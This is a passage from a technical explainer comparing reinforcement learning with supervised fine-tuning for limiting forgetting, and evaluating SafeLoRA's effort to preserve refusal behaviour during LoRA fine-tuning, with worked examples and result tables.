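Take the ticket from the previous section with two equally good replies, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.60 for X and 0.20 for Y, leaving 0.20 for a wrong reply. If the company samples replies from the model and discards the wrong ones, the rest contain X and Y in a ratio of three to one. A model that matched them would give X 0.75 and Y 0.25. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that always succeed, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, here measured as

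Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p₀(y)) = ln(1/0.8) = 0.22,

where q is the new distribution and p₀ the base model's. If the support staff always write Y, a model that matches them has a divergence of ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. Both models answer the ticket correctly every time.

*Retaining by Doing* compares reinforcement learning with supervised training on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows changes in percentage points, and a negative loss means performance on the other tasks improved.

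| Model and target task | Gain, supervised | Loss elsewhere, supervised | Gain, reinforcement | Loss elsewhere, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

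Reinforcement learning gained about seven points less than supervised fine-tuning on IFEval, but it gained nearly as much or far more on the other target tasks, with almost no loss outside the task being trained. Some of the forgetting under supervised fine-tuning may come from a high learning rate. In a separate comparison, training with a learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting but didn't reach the same target score, even with more epochs.

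Both studies attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen model on science questions using only its own correct answers, with new ones sampled at every step, and it retained about as much of its earlier ability as it did with full reinforcement learning. A method that learned from another model's good and bad answers behaved like supervised training. In *Retaining by Doing*, removing the usual KL-divergence penalty made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

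Models also forget less when they train on answers they wrote recently. Models trained on correct answers they had written before training began still forgot a lot, while models that wrote new answers at the start of each epoch forgot little or nothing. A likely reason is that fresh samples from the current model don't, on average, pull it in any direction, so only the removal of wrong answers changes it, whereas a fixed set keeps pulling it towards the particular wording of those answers.

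The evidence for LoRA comes mainly from Huang and colleagues, whose rank-8 adapter improved on the general tests after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Trained on medicine, the same method gained only 0.73 points in that domain and lost 4.17 on the general tests. Nearly all of that loss was in factual questions, where the score fell from 26.40% to 11.08%. Supervised LoRA had lost 10.91 points, but its learning rate was 20 times higher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the model's own answers.

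Reinforcement learning also takes more compute. A 200-step run took about 200 GPU-hours, compared with about 100 for a typical supervised LoRA run on a 7-billion-parameter model, including its evaluation. The developer also needs a reliable way to check the model's answers. A program can verify the answer to a mathematics problem, but the ticket company might have to pay staff to approve replies. Finally, the base model must already succeed some of the time. The Qwen model that couldn't write a single valid FORM program on the main benchmark would have produced almost no successful attempts to reinforce.

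### Protecting refusal

SafeLoRA edits a finished adapter to preserve refusal. It needs the model's weights from before and after safety training, and treats the difference between them as the directions that matter for safety. In each layer, it projects the adapter's update ΔW onto those directions, and replaces the update with the projection if the two are too dissimilar.

Suppose there is one safety direction, (1, 0), and the update is (3, 4). The update's projection onto that direction is (3, 0), and the cosine similarity between the update and its projection is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, SafeLoRA would delete the 4, which may be the part that helps the model answer tickets. Projection also keeps movement against the safety direction, so an update of (−3, 4) would become (−3, 0). The method therefore offers no guarantee and needs testing.

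Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with plain LoRA. They used the most accurate checkpoint for plain LoRA, and both the most accurate checkpoint and the least harmful one for SafeLoRA. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy on the target task, then the harmfulness rate. The table leaves out the two datasets with one-word answers, where the safety classifier was unreliable.

| Model and training data | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, least harmful |
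|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, GSM8K | 35.8% / 11.2% | 32.7% / 7.2% | 31.1% / 5.7% |
| Llama 1B, Science10k | 55.4% / 10.8% | 47.4% / 8.3% | 46.3% / 6.0% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Llama 8B, Science10k | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| Qwen 4B, GSM8K | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 78.1% / 6.6% |
| Qwen 4B, Science10k | 75.3% / 14.2% | 76.8% / 8.3% | 76.8% / 8.3% |
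| Qwen 8B, GSM8K | 76.8% / 7.0% | 81.6% / 5.9% | 71.0% / 5.1% |
| Qwen 8B, Science10k | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

On mathematics, halving the larger Llama model's harmfulness rate would have lowered its accuracy by less than a point. Choosing the least harmful checkpoint instead would have lowered accuracy by another 18 points and the harmfulness rate by another 0.7 points. On science questions, the same model lost 4.1 to 6.3 points of accuracy, and its most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint was more harmful than plain LoRA.

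The Qwen 4B model improved on both measures with both datasets, while the 8B model got worse on both measures after training on science. Deleting part of an update also makes it smaller, so some of the improvements could come from the reduced size, as they do when a whole adapter is shrunk. Running the same tests on the plain LoRA update multiplied by a suitable c would show whether the safety directions add anything.

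### Choosing how strong to make the remedy

Depending on the remedy, the developer has to decide how much general text to add, how large to make λ or c, or how often to collect new answers from the model. A developer who relied on target validation alone would often choose no remedy at all. In the two-weight example, the target loss is lowest with no penalty and no shrinking. For both Llama models in the SafeLoRA comparison, plain LoRA was more accurate on mathematics and science, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen plain LoRA.

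A remedy sometimes also improves the target score, as adding a little pretraining data did when target data was scarce. Even then, the strength that gives the best target score may not retain enough of the model's other capabilities. The company would have to run its retention tests at several strengths and choose the adapter with the best ticket score among those that stay within its limits. The tests need examples that weren't used in the remedy. If the company mixes Spanish requests into the training data, it should test the adapter on new Spanish requests, and also on harmful requests, since the Spanish examples may not help preserve refusal.
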